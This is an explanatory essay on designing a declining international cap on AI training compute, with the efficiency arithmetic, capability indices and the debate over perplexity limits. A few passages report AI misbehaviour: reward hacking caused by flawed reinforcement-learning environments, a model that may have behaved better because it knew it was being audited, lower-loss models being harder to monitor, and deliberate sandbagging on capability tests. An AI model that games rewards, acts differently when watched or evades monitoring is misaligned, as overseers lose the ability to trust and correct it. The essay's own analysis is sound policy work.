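# How fast an international cap on AI training compute would have to fall

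## Why would a cap on training compute have to fall?

A compute cap is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a single AI model. Some proposed international agreements on AI include one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, has drafted such an agreement. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the draft sets the limit at 10^24 operations, which is far fewer than it takes to train the strongest current models.

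Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of fewer operations, so a model that just fits under a fixed cap in 2030 will very probably be stronger than one that just fits under it in 2027. For this reason, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in 2023 for a cap that falls over time.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine how it responds to an input. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer calculates forward through the parameters to produce a prediction, then backward to work out how each parameter should change. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning additions and multiplications, performed over the whole run.

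FLOP/s, unlike FLOP, measures a chip's speed in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, which can do 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 does 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

For most language models there is a shortcut that needs no information about chips. The forward calculation takes about two operations per parameter per token (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward one about four, so:

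training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula to companies that need to know their duties under the EU's AI Act. In one worked example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's ceiling is about thirteen times higher. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists the compute of recent open models. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, comes to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. It is small enough by current standards to run on a good home computer, but it would exceed MIRI's ceiling.

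The other way to get the number is to multiply the count of chips by their top speed, the running time, and the fraction of top speed they reach in practice. Nvidia's H100 has a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. If it reaches half of that, as the Commission assumes, 10^24 FLOP takes about 560,000 chip-hours. Heim and Koessler assume that a chip rents for $1.80 an hour, so the run would cost about a million dollars. MIRI gives the same figure for a run at its limit.

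Developers first pretrain a model to predict a very large body of text, then shape it into something useful in post-training. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning, the main part of post-training, teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, among other things. Pretraining used to take nearly all the compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, estimates that fine-tuning on example answers added only about 1% to the pretraining compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B. For the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it puts post-training's share at about 20%.

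Inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions, also takes compute. A model that computes for longer on a question often gives a better answer, but a cap on training compute does not limit inference.

### Why limit compute and not capability?

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, which seems more sensible if that is the worry. But nobody knows a model's capabilities until someone has trained it, and if it turns out to be dangerous, MIRI argues, "by then it might be too late". Capability tests are also unreliable. Heim and Koessler point out that testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, that small changes in a question's wording can change the score a lot, and that a company could build a model to do badly on the test.

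Developers can know how much compute a training run will use before it starts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta settled on 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for training its largest Llama 3 model and chose the model's size to suit. Erben and colleagues think that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the final pretraining run whether it will cross a given threshold. Outsiders can check the amount too, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can report this without looking at the customer's code or data. And at any one moment, a developer who uses less compute to stay under a cap, with the same algorithms and data, gets a weaker model.

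Evidence for this link between compute and ability comes from scaling laws, which researchers found by training and comparing many models of different sizes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reported that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls smoothly and predictably as training compute grows. In those results, ten times the compute cut the loss by only roughly a tenth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, also describes large increases in compute yielding modest reductions in loss. Small reductions can still matter a great deal, because models with lower loss tend to do better on real tasks.

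Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because it correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, each imperfectly. They want regulators to use a threshold as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and generally not to let it settle what a developer must do. A cap is a much blunter use of the same number. MIRI argues that governments can define and enforce a FLOP limit before a dangerous model exists, and that uncertainty about where the danger begins is a reason to set the limit low. The argument about timing seems right to me, but it doesn't show that the limit tracks danger well, and MIRI itself describes compute as only roughly tracking capability.

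One alternative to capping compute is to limit perplexity. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards partly on it. Better pretraining methods would not erode a perplexity limit, because it applies to the result of pretraining and not to the effort put in. But it would miss whatever post-training adds, and developers can only forecast perplexity before a run, not measure it. Developers could also game it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably look poor at predicting ordinary text. They would still welcome such a limit as one measure among several.

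### How better algorithms and data erode the cap

A scaling law describes how a model improves along a predictable curve as compute increases, provided the algorithms and data stay fixed. Changing either one shifts the curve, which is why MIRI says the laws cannot forecast what the whole field will achieve with a given number of FLOP.

Some of these changes are mundane. For Llama 3, Meta enlarged the model's vocabulary to 128,000 tokens, so each token covers more text on average and the model processes more text for the same compute. The architecture hardly changed from Llama 2, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* credits the improvement mainly to better and more varied data and larger scale.

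The efficiency gain from a change is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given capability. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by all the efficiency gained since some base year. It is the amount of compute that the same performance would have taken with the base year's methods. If efficiency triples in a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP does what took 3 × 10^24 a year before. An inspector would count 10^24 operations for a run of that size in either year and find it legal, although the later run has three times the effective compute.

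Two OpenAI models illustrate this. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the training compute of GPT-3, released in 2020, as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Training gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about the same amount, but it does substantially better on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The comparison comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its researcher Anson Ho concludes from a range of such evidence that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls several-fold each year. Ho suspects that most of this decline comes from better data, so the usual name for it, "algorithmic progress", may be misleading.

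If governments had capped training compute at 10^26 FLOP in 2024 and never lowered the cap, by 2026 it would have allowed models well beyond any that existed when they signed. In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed the frontier of AI between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and thought that a threshold of 10^26 probably caught no existing model. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, used less than 10^26. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes post-training and calls it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. A reply to the post notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

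Estimates of how fast AI algorithms and data are improving measure either catch-up progress or frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability that a model has already reached. Frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms and data to reaching capabilities that no model has had before.

### Why cheaper chips make no difference

Chips also improve, but that does not require a cap set in FLOP to fall. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. This makes a run of 10^24 FLOP cheaper, and faster chips finish it sooner, but the run still consists of 10^24 operations and yields the same model. A cap set in dollars or chip-hours would allow more computation every year as hardware improved.

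The AI Act tells the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" when it updates the Act's compute threshold, and Heim and Koessler suspect this reflects a misunderstanding. Better chips let more people afford to reach the threshold, so more people could break a cap, but they don't reduce the amount of compute needed to train a given model.

Chips can also gain speed by calculating with less precise numbers. The Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. If a cap used the same rule, switching to less precise numbers would not allow a developer to perform more operations.

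### The rate the cap has to match

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes efficiency progress as either less compute for the same capability or more capability for the same compute. Under a fixed cap, efficiency progress makes the permitted models more capable. If efficiency triples every year, the best model allowed by a cap of 10^24 FLOP has the effective compute of a 3 × 10^24 FLOP run after one year, 9 × 10^24 after two and 2.7 × 10^25 after three.

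Lowering the cap offsets gains in efficiency only if the cap falls fast enough. If the compute needed for a fixed capability shrinks by a factor of g each year (the efficiency rate) and governments lower the cap by a factor of d each year (the decline rate), the effective compute that the cap allows grows by a factor of g/d each year. With g = 3 and a cap that halves annually (d = 2), effective compute still grows by half every year. It stops growing only when d is at least as large as g.

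Erben and colleagues advise the EU against tying its threshold to a fixed level of capability, which they think gets harder to track as efficiency improves. They would rather raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and use it to find the ten or twenty most advanced models. That is reasonable advice for deciding which models to inspect, but it does not apply to a prohibition, because a cap that rises with the most advanced models would not limit how advanced they become.

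Heim and Koessler agree that a threshold that falls at the pace of efficiency gains keeps tracking the same level of capability. But if the aim is to hold risk steady, they treat that pace as an upper limit. Society may get better at defending itself against models of a given capability, and the threshold could then fall more slowly, stay the same or rise.

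## What level of capability is the cap meant to hold?

A cap that falls as fast as efficiency improves holds the capability of the strongest permitted model constant, but governments still have to choose the level. They could freeze capability at the level of the best model that exists when they sign. They could allow progress beyond that, up to the point where they think AI becomes too dangerous. Or they could hold new models well below the best existing one, to leave room for mistakes.

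### What each target means for the schedule

Suppose that the best model when the agreement is signed took 10^26 FLOP to train and that efficiency triples every year. To keep models from exceeding that level of capability, the cap would have to start at 10^26 FLOP and immediately begin falling to a third of its value each year. This target leaves no margin for underestimating efficiency gains. If efficiency improves fivefold a year instead, then after one year the cap would permit models with 1.7 times the effective compute of the best model at signing.

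Suppose the danger line lies at ten times the effective compute of the best model. The cap could then start at 10^27 FLOP and fall threefold a year, or stay at 10^26 FLOP for about two years before falling. The factor of ten is the weak point, because nobody has trained a model at the danger line or knows how much compute that would take.

With a safety margin, the cap might start at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute used to train the best model. Even if governments never lowered the cap, permitted models would take about four years to match that model through efficiency gains. If governments lowered the cap threefold a year while efficiency improved fivefold a year, the margin would last nine years.

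If efficiency improves equally fast at every level of capability, which it may not, the cap falls by the same factor for all of these targets once it starts falling. The rate needed for a freeze or a margin depends on catch-up progress, which researchers can measure from existing models, but the rate for a danger line beyond every existing model depends on frontier progress, which is much harder to observe.

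### Aiming at the danger line but staying below the frontier

MIRI wants to ensure that nobody ever trains a superintelligence or another unacceptably dangerous AI. This is different from stopping AI at the current frontier, which somebody worried about jobs might want, since even a slightly better model could greatly affect employment. MIRI hopes that the danger line lies above the best existing models, and it wants the world to have the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. That aim alone would put the cap above the frontier.

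MIRI would set the cap below current capability because nobody knows how far away the dangerous level is. It compares the situation to driving in fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, when the driver ought to brake hard. MIRI also thinks the dangerous level may be close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and there were anecdotes of models speeding up AI research inside the companies. MIRI is particularly worried about models that can do AI research, because its draft agreement restricts that research and inspectors would find the restriction harder to verify if many people had such models.

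Delay is another reason for a margin. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after it wrote the proposal. If efficiency triples each year, the effective compute of permitted models will grow by a factor of three to nine before the cap takes effect.

A low cap would prevent people from building some useful AI, and MIRI accepts that this loss could be large. But its draft lets people keep using models from before the agreement, so the world would still have the strongest AI it had already built. This could undermine a freeze, because further training can make an old model better than anything that existed at signing. The draft therefore limits post-training separately.

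The possibility that AI might become dangerous just above the frontier is a good reason to set the cap below it. But that uncertainty doesn't show how far below the cap should be, and MIRI calls its number a best guess.

### Saying where the danger line is

Developers usually define dangerous levels of capability by particular abilities. According to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some companies' safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with a basic technical background create and deploy biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. To test for this, evaluators can ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, with and without the model, and compare how often they succeed.

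A test of that kind measures something close to the danger itself, but it is a poor basis for a schedule because it doesn't show how far today's models are from the danger line or how quickly they are approaching it. To measure both, governments need a scale that includes today's models and the danger line.

A government could state the cap's target as a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general measure of AI models' capability. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, sets a threshold this way, proposing that companies spend a quarter of their compute on safety by the time models reach 205 points. One forecasting model places AI that outperforms top human experts at 210, but that figure is an extrapolation some 40 points above the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

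### Single benchmarks

The simplest scale is one test with a fixed set of questions. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When the test came out in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and the older GPT-2 scored 32.4%, while random guessing would score 25%. Scores rose to 86.4% for GPT-4 by 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have largely stopped reporting the score.

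A test like this can distinguish models for only a few years. If a treaty had defined the 2024 frontier as a score of 88.7% on MMLU, inspectors would soon have had only two or three points to tell a slightly better model from a far better one.

Developers can also train models on material that resembles a test's questions, which makes scores on that test rise faster than ability elsewhere. Measuring efficiency with that test then overstates how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling.

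### Composite indices

A composite index combines many tests so that new ones can take over as old ones saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners developed for comparing people who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* adapted it to AI. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, which describes how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is:

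score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. One far above it should score nearly 100%, so the benchmark gives little information about how capable that model is. The statistician finds the values of C, D and s that best fit the table of all known scores. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that the table can have many gaps. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale if other models link their tests.

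The index has no natural units. As a rough guide, which ptd takes from Epoch's documentation, five points used to correspond to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete.

The estimates are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* reports Epoch's estimate of the frontier trend as 16.6 points a year. The interval therefore covers about five months of progress, which leaves a lot of room to dispute whether a model has broken the law.

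An index's scores also depend on what it includes. Anthropic built its own version of Epoch's index. According to a page of notes called *Epoch AI*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to the company, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has a simpler Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of a model's scores on a set of tests. When the firm replaces some of the tests, an unchanged model's score can change. A treaty that relied on either kind of index would have to name a version and specify who may revise it.

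The terms of a freeze would also have to specify which models count. Anthropic's best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 on the company's index, but a model it was using internally in November 2026 scores 186.3. These figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of Kaplan's post on pacing. The 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. If "the best model at signing" includes secret models, the developers who hold them would have a large influence on the level of capability the cap is meant to hold.

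### Pretraining loss

To measure loss, a developer has the model predict, token by token, text that was kept out of its training data. The loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

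Loss has advantages as a scale. It reflects a very wide range of abilities in a single number, and it saturates more slowly than a benchmark. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and a fall in loss can be a sign of abilities that no test has yet detected.

But the number depends on the text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, raises the concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It adds that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

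The choice of text may matter less than critics fear. Ivanov calculated the perplexity of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, and the results correlated strongly across the three.

MIRI's more basic objection is that a loss figure means nothing until someone ties it to what models can do in the real world.

### The dispute over a perplexity limit

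In November 2026 Pachocki tried to make that connection for OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity, or loss, of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists these levels and reports that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's best unreleased model is already at 0.732.

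Pachocki proposed that developers set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they meet a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Developers would pause voluntarily at successive levels, unlike under a treaty that fixes a single level. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki himself raised: companies' figures are hard to compare, perplexity is far removed from the tests people act on, it misses advances made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

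The levels Pachocki lists come mostly from hindsight. Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. So setting a perplexity limit would require guessing where danger begins, just as MIRI has to do when setting a limit in FLOP.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December. He praised OpenAI for publishing the data, published Anthropic's own loss figures in return, and gave three objections to basing a limit on loss.

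The first was that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. The scores below are from Anthropic's version of the capability index, as 机器之心 reports them. The two companies' loss figures are on different scales, so they can only be compared within a company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
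| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss set between the two would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

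OpenAI's models show the same problem over a longer period. *Don't Worry About the Vase* observes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. If developers had tried to freeze AI in 2023 with a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss, the limit would have allowed most of what OpenAI released over those years.

Kaplan also argued that developers could manipulate measured loss. Under a limit they would want their models to look weaker, and they could raise the loss in many ways without harming the finished product. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training text. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would barely affect sales. To lower a capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or deceive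 the evaluators, which Kaplan thinks auditors would catch more easily. That seems right for models on public sale, but less so for a model that a company uses only for its own research.

Kaplan's remaining objection was that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning. They would take smaller base models and train them much more heavily in the later stage, perhaps even moving some ordinary text prediction into it. Kaplan thinks this is more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody intended. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (tasks with automatic rewards) and says flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

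To support the claim that stronger base models are safer, Anthropic compared four models post-trained in the same period. In an automated audit, where a lower score means less misalignment, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and the strongest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Four models is a small sample, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the audit. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. He also concedes to OpenAI that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

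Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, but would also measure capability after training, test whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would examine models before release. He does not want to fall back on compute, because he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. If he is right, a fixed cap at 10^26 FLOP would not hold capability at any particular level.

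Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, considered a simple version of the proposal in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They judged it good but weaker than other ways of slowing AI down. They think an independent body could easily put together a shared test set for comparing models' perplexity. They worry more about gaming, because it may be unclear what counts as gaming. For example, a company might have honest reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, which could change the model's perplexity. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

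They also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher. A perplexity limit would not prevent that, and such a system could probably build smarter ones despite the limit.

Their other main concern is overhang, the stock of better methods that builds up while a limit stops anyone from using them at full scale. Someone could steal these methods, or a company could abandon the limit and catch up very quickly. A falling compute cap also creates overhang. If efficiency triples annually for three years and the cap falls to match, a developer who then illegally trains at the original cap gets 27 times the original effective compute.

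Larsen and colleagues would like the proposal much better if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes an alternative that targets research directly. Companies would log what all their chips are doing and move most of them away from research on capabilities. In the paper's illustration, this research takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it. This also creates an overhang, because a company could move the chips back.

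### Two measures, two decline rates

The choice between loss and an index changes how fast a compute cap has to fall. Ivanov, working at the research group Aether, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Post-training teaches these models to work through a problem at length before answering. He measured the perplexity of each one's base model, then fitted a linear formula that predicts the finished model's score on the Epoch index from that perplexity and the release date.

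At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of the progress would have continued if pretraining had stopped improving. Ivanov doubts whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models, particularly if a limit left post-training as the only way to improve them.

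Suppose better pretraining methods cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by two-thirds each year. A cap meant to hold loss constant would then have to fall at the same rate. Index scores would still rise by 6.9 points a year under that cap, so a cap meant to hold the index constant would have to fall faster.

How much faster the cap must fall depends on how many points a model gains from extra compute. If ten times the pretraining compute adds 10 points, then cancelling 6.9 points means cutting the cap by a further factor of 10^0.69, or about 4.9. The cap would then have to fall about fifteenfold a year (3 × 4.9). If ten times the compute adds 20 points, the further factor is about 2.2, and the cap would have to fall six- to sevenfold a year (3 × 2.2).

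Over three years, the cap would have to fall by a factor of 27 to hold loss constant. To hold the index constant, it would have to fall by a factor of about 300 in the milder case and 3,000 in the other. Both index figures are probably too high for a cap that counts all training compute, because some of the 6.9 points came from using more compute for post-training, which such a cap would restrict, and some came from running models for longer on each question.

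## How does an efficiency rate become a schedule for the cap?

Suppose that on the day an agreement takes effect, a developer needs C0 FLOP to reach the target capability level. If the efficiency rate is g, a developer will need C0/g a year later and C0/g² the year after that. To hold new models at the target, the cap has to equal the amount needed at the time:

cap after t years = C0 / g^t

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the same reasoning to chips. At g = 3, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024 (10,000/3² ≈ 1,100).

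The time t can also be a fraction of a year. At g = 3 the cap falls by about 9% a month, at g = 10 by 17%, and at g = 60 by 29%.

C0 should be the least compute anyone needs to reach the target. The first model to reach it may have used much more. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that GPT-5 took about a fifth of the training compute. If governments had used Grok 4's compute as C0, their cap would have started about five times too high. At g = 3, the whole schedule would have run about a year and a half late.

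### Halving times and yearly factors

Researchers often report efficiency progress as a halving time, which is the time in which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by half. If h is the halving time in years, then g^h = 2. Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides gives:

h = ln 2 / ln g

If efficiency improves by a factor of g a year, the compute needed for a given capability halves every h = ln 2/ln g years. For g = 3, h is 0.693/1.099 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months. The reverse conversion is g = 2^(1/h). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates in different units: a halving time of 8 months, a factor of about 4 a year and a factor of about 3 a year. As halving times, these are 8, about 6 and about 7.6 months, so they nearly agree.

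Sometimes the only figure available is a total gain over several years. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) converts such a gain into a number of doublings per year. For example, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and equates this to a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. A factor of 44 is about five and a half doublings, which take a little over seven years at that pace. Efficiency therefore grows by a factor of 2^(12/16), or about 1.7, each year.

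Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. In the table below, the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP.

| g | Halving time (months) | Cap after 1 year | Cap after 2 years | Cap after 3 years | Years until cap reaches 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2.6 |
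| 10 | 3.6 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^21 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 5.0 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.1 |

The last column matters because MIRI's draft treaty only regulates training runs above 10^22 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to report those runs and get approval for them. If the cap fell below 10^22 FLOP and the reporting threshold didn't, developers could break the cap with runs they never had to report.

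As the cap falls, fewer chips are needed to break it. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored data centres. At top speed, 16 H100s need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP but only about a week to perform 10^22. Scher and colleagues point out that at g = 3, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to monitor also shrinks by a factor of three each year. A 16-chip limit would fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three.

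Barnett thinks that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. An H100, which is much more powerful than a consumer chip, can do about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at top speed. A cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP falls below that amount after a little over three years at g = 3, and after 18 months at g = 10. Governments could keep lowering the cap after that, but they would struggle to enforce it.

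*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes a performance effect, in which a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets a better model, from an access effect, in which more people can afford a given capability. A cap that falls by a factor of g each year cancels the performance effect for anyone who obeys it, but does nothing about the access effect. If a run at the target level costs a million dollars today, it will cost about $37,000 in three years at g = 3, even if chips get no cheaper.

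### What happens if the decline rate is wrong

When the decline rate d differs from g, the effective compute that the cap permits changes by a factor of g/d each year. After t years the error is:

permitted effective compute / intended effective compute = (g/d)^t

If governments lower the cap threefold each year while efficiency improves tenfold, developers can use 3.3 times the intended effective compute after one year, 11 times after two and 37 times after three. If governments instead lower the cap tenfold each year while efficiency improves threefold, the cap becomes too low by the same factors and prohibits models far weaker than the ones governments meant to stop.

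A small error in d is tolerable for a while. If d is 9 and g is 10, the cap is only 37% too high after three years. But nobody knows g that precisely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. If governments chose d = 10, the cap after two years would be 25 times too high if g were 50, and 25 times too low if g were 2. After three years, it would be off by a factor of 125 in either case.

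When governments discover such an error, they have to make up the missed reductions as well as correct the rate. If they had lowered the cap threefold a year for two years and then learned that g was 10, they would have to cut it elevenfold at once and then continue at tenfold a year. Correcting only the rate would leave the cap permanently eleven times too high.

### Cutting the cap in steps

A treaty body would probably revise the cap at intervals of R years. If each new cap equals the compute needed on the day of the revision, it then gets steadily looser, and just before the next revision it is too high by a factor of g^R.

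To stay within the target throughout, the treaty body has to set each cap at the amount that developers will need at the end of the interval. The cap is then too strict at the beginning, by the same factor. Here is the first year at g = 10, starting from 10^24 FLOP, with all amounts in units of 10^23 FLOP:

| Months | Compute needed for the target, start to end | Cap with annual steps | Cap with quarterly steps |
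|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 10 to 5.6 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| 3–6 | 5.6 to 3.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 6–9 | 3.2 to 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 9–12 | 1.8 to 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At g = 10, annual steps leave developers with a tenth of the compute that the target would allow at the start of each year, while quarterly steps never leave them with less than 56% of it. Both schedules are equally safe, so the treaty body can allow much more compute by meeting quarterly. The difference is smaller at g = 3, where annual steps reduce the allowance by up to a factor of 3 and quarterly steps by up to a factor of 1.3.

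To keep this gap below a factor of two, the treaty body has to revise the cap at least once per halving time, which is about every seven months at g = 3, every three and a half months at g = 10 and every two months at g = 60.

A long training run may start under one cap and finish under a lower one. The cap from the starting date could reasonably apply to the whole run if the developer sticks to the methods available then, because the finished model will be no better than the target. MIRI's draft would make the developer's methods fairly easy to check, because developers submit their code and data before a monitored run and the treaty body approves in advance a set of small changes they may make during the run.

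### Delay between measurement and effect

The treaty body also works with old figures. Someone has to release a model, others have to test it and estimate its training compute, and then governments have to agree on a new cap. If this takes L years, the compute needed for the target has fallen by another factor of g^L by the time the cap takes effect. A six-month delay makes the cap 1.7 times too high at g = 3, 3.2 times too high at g = 10 and 7.7 times too high at g = 60.

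To stay within the target until the next revision, the treaty body has to divide the measured figure by g^(L + R), where g is the yearly efficiency factor, L is the delay and R is the time between revisions, both in years. With g = 10, a six-month delay and annual revisions, it divides by 10^1.5, or about 32. If it cuts the delay to three months and revises the cap quarterly, it divides by only about 3.2.

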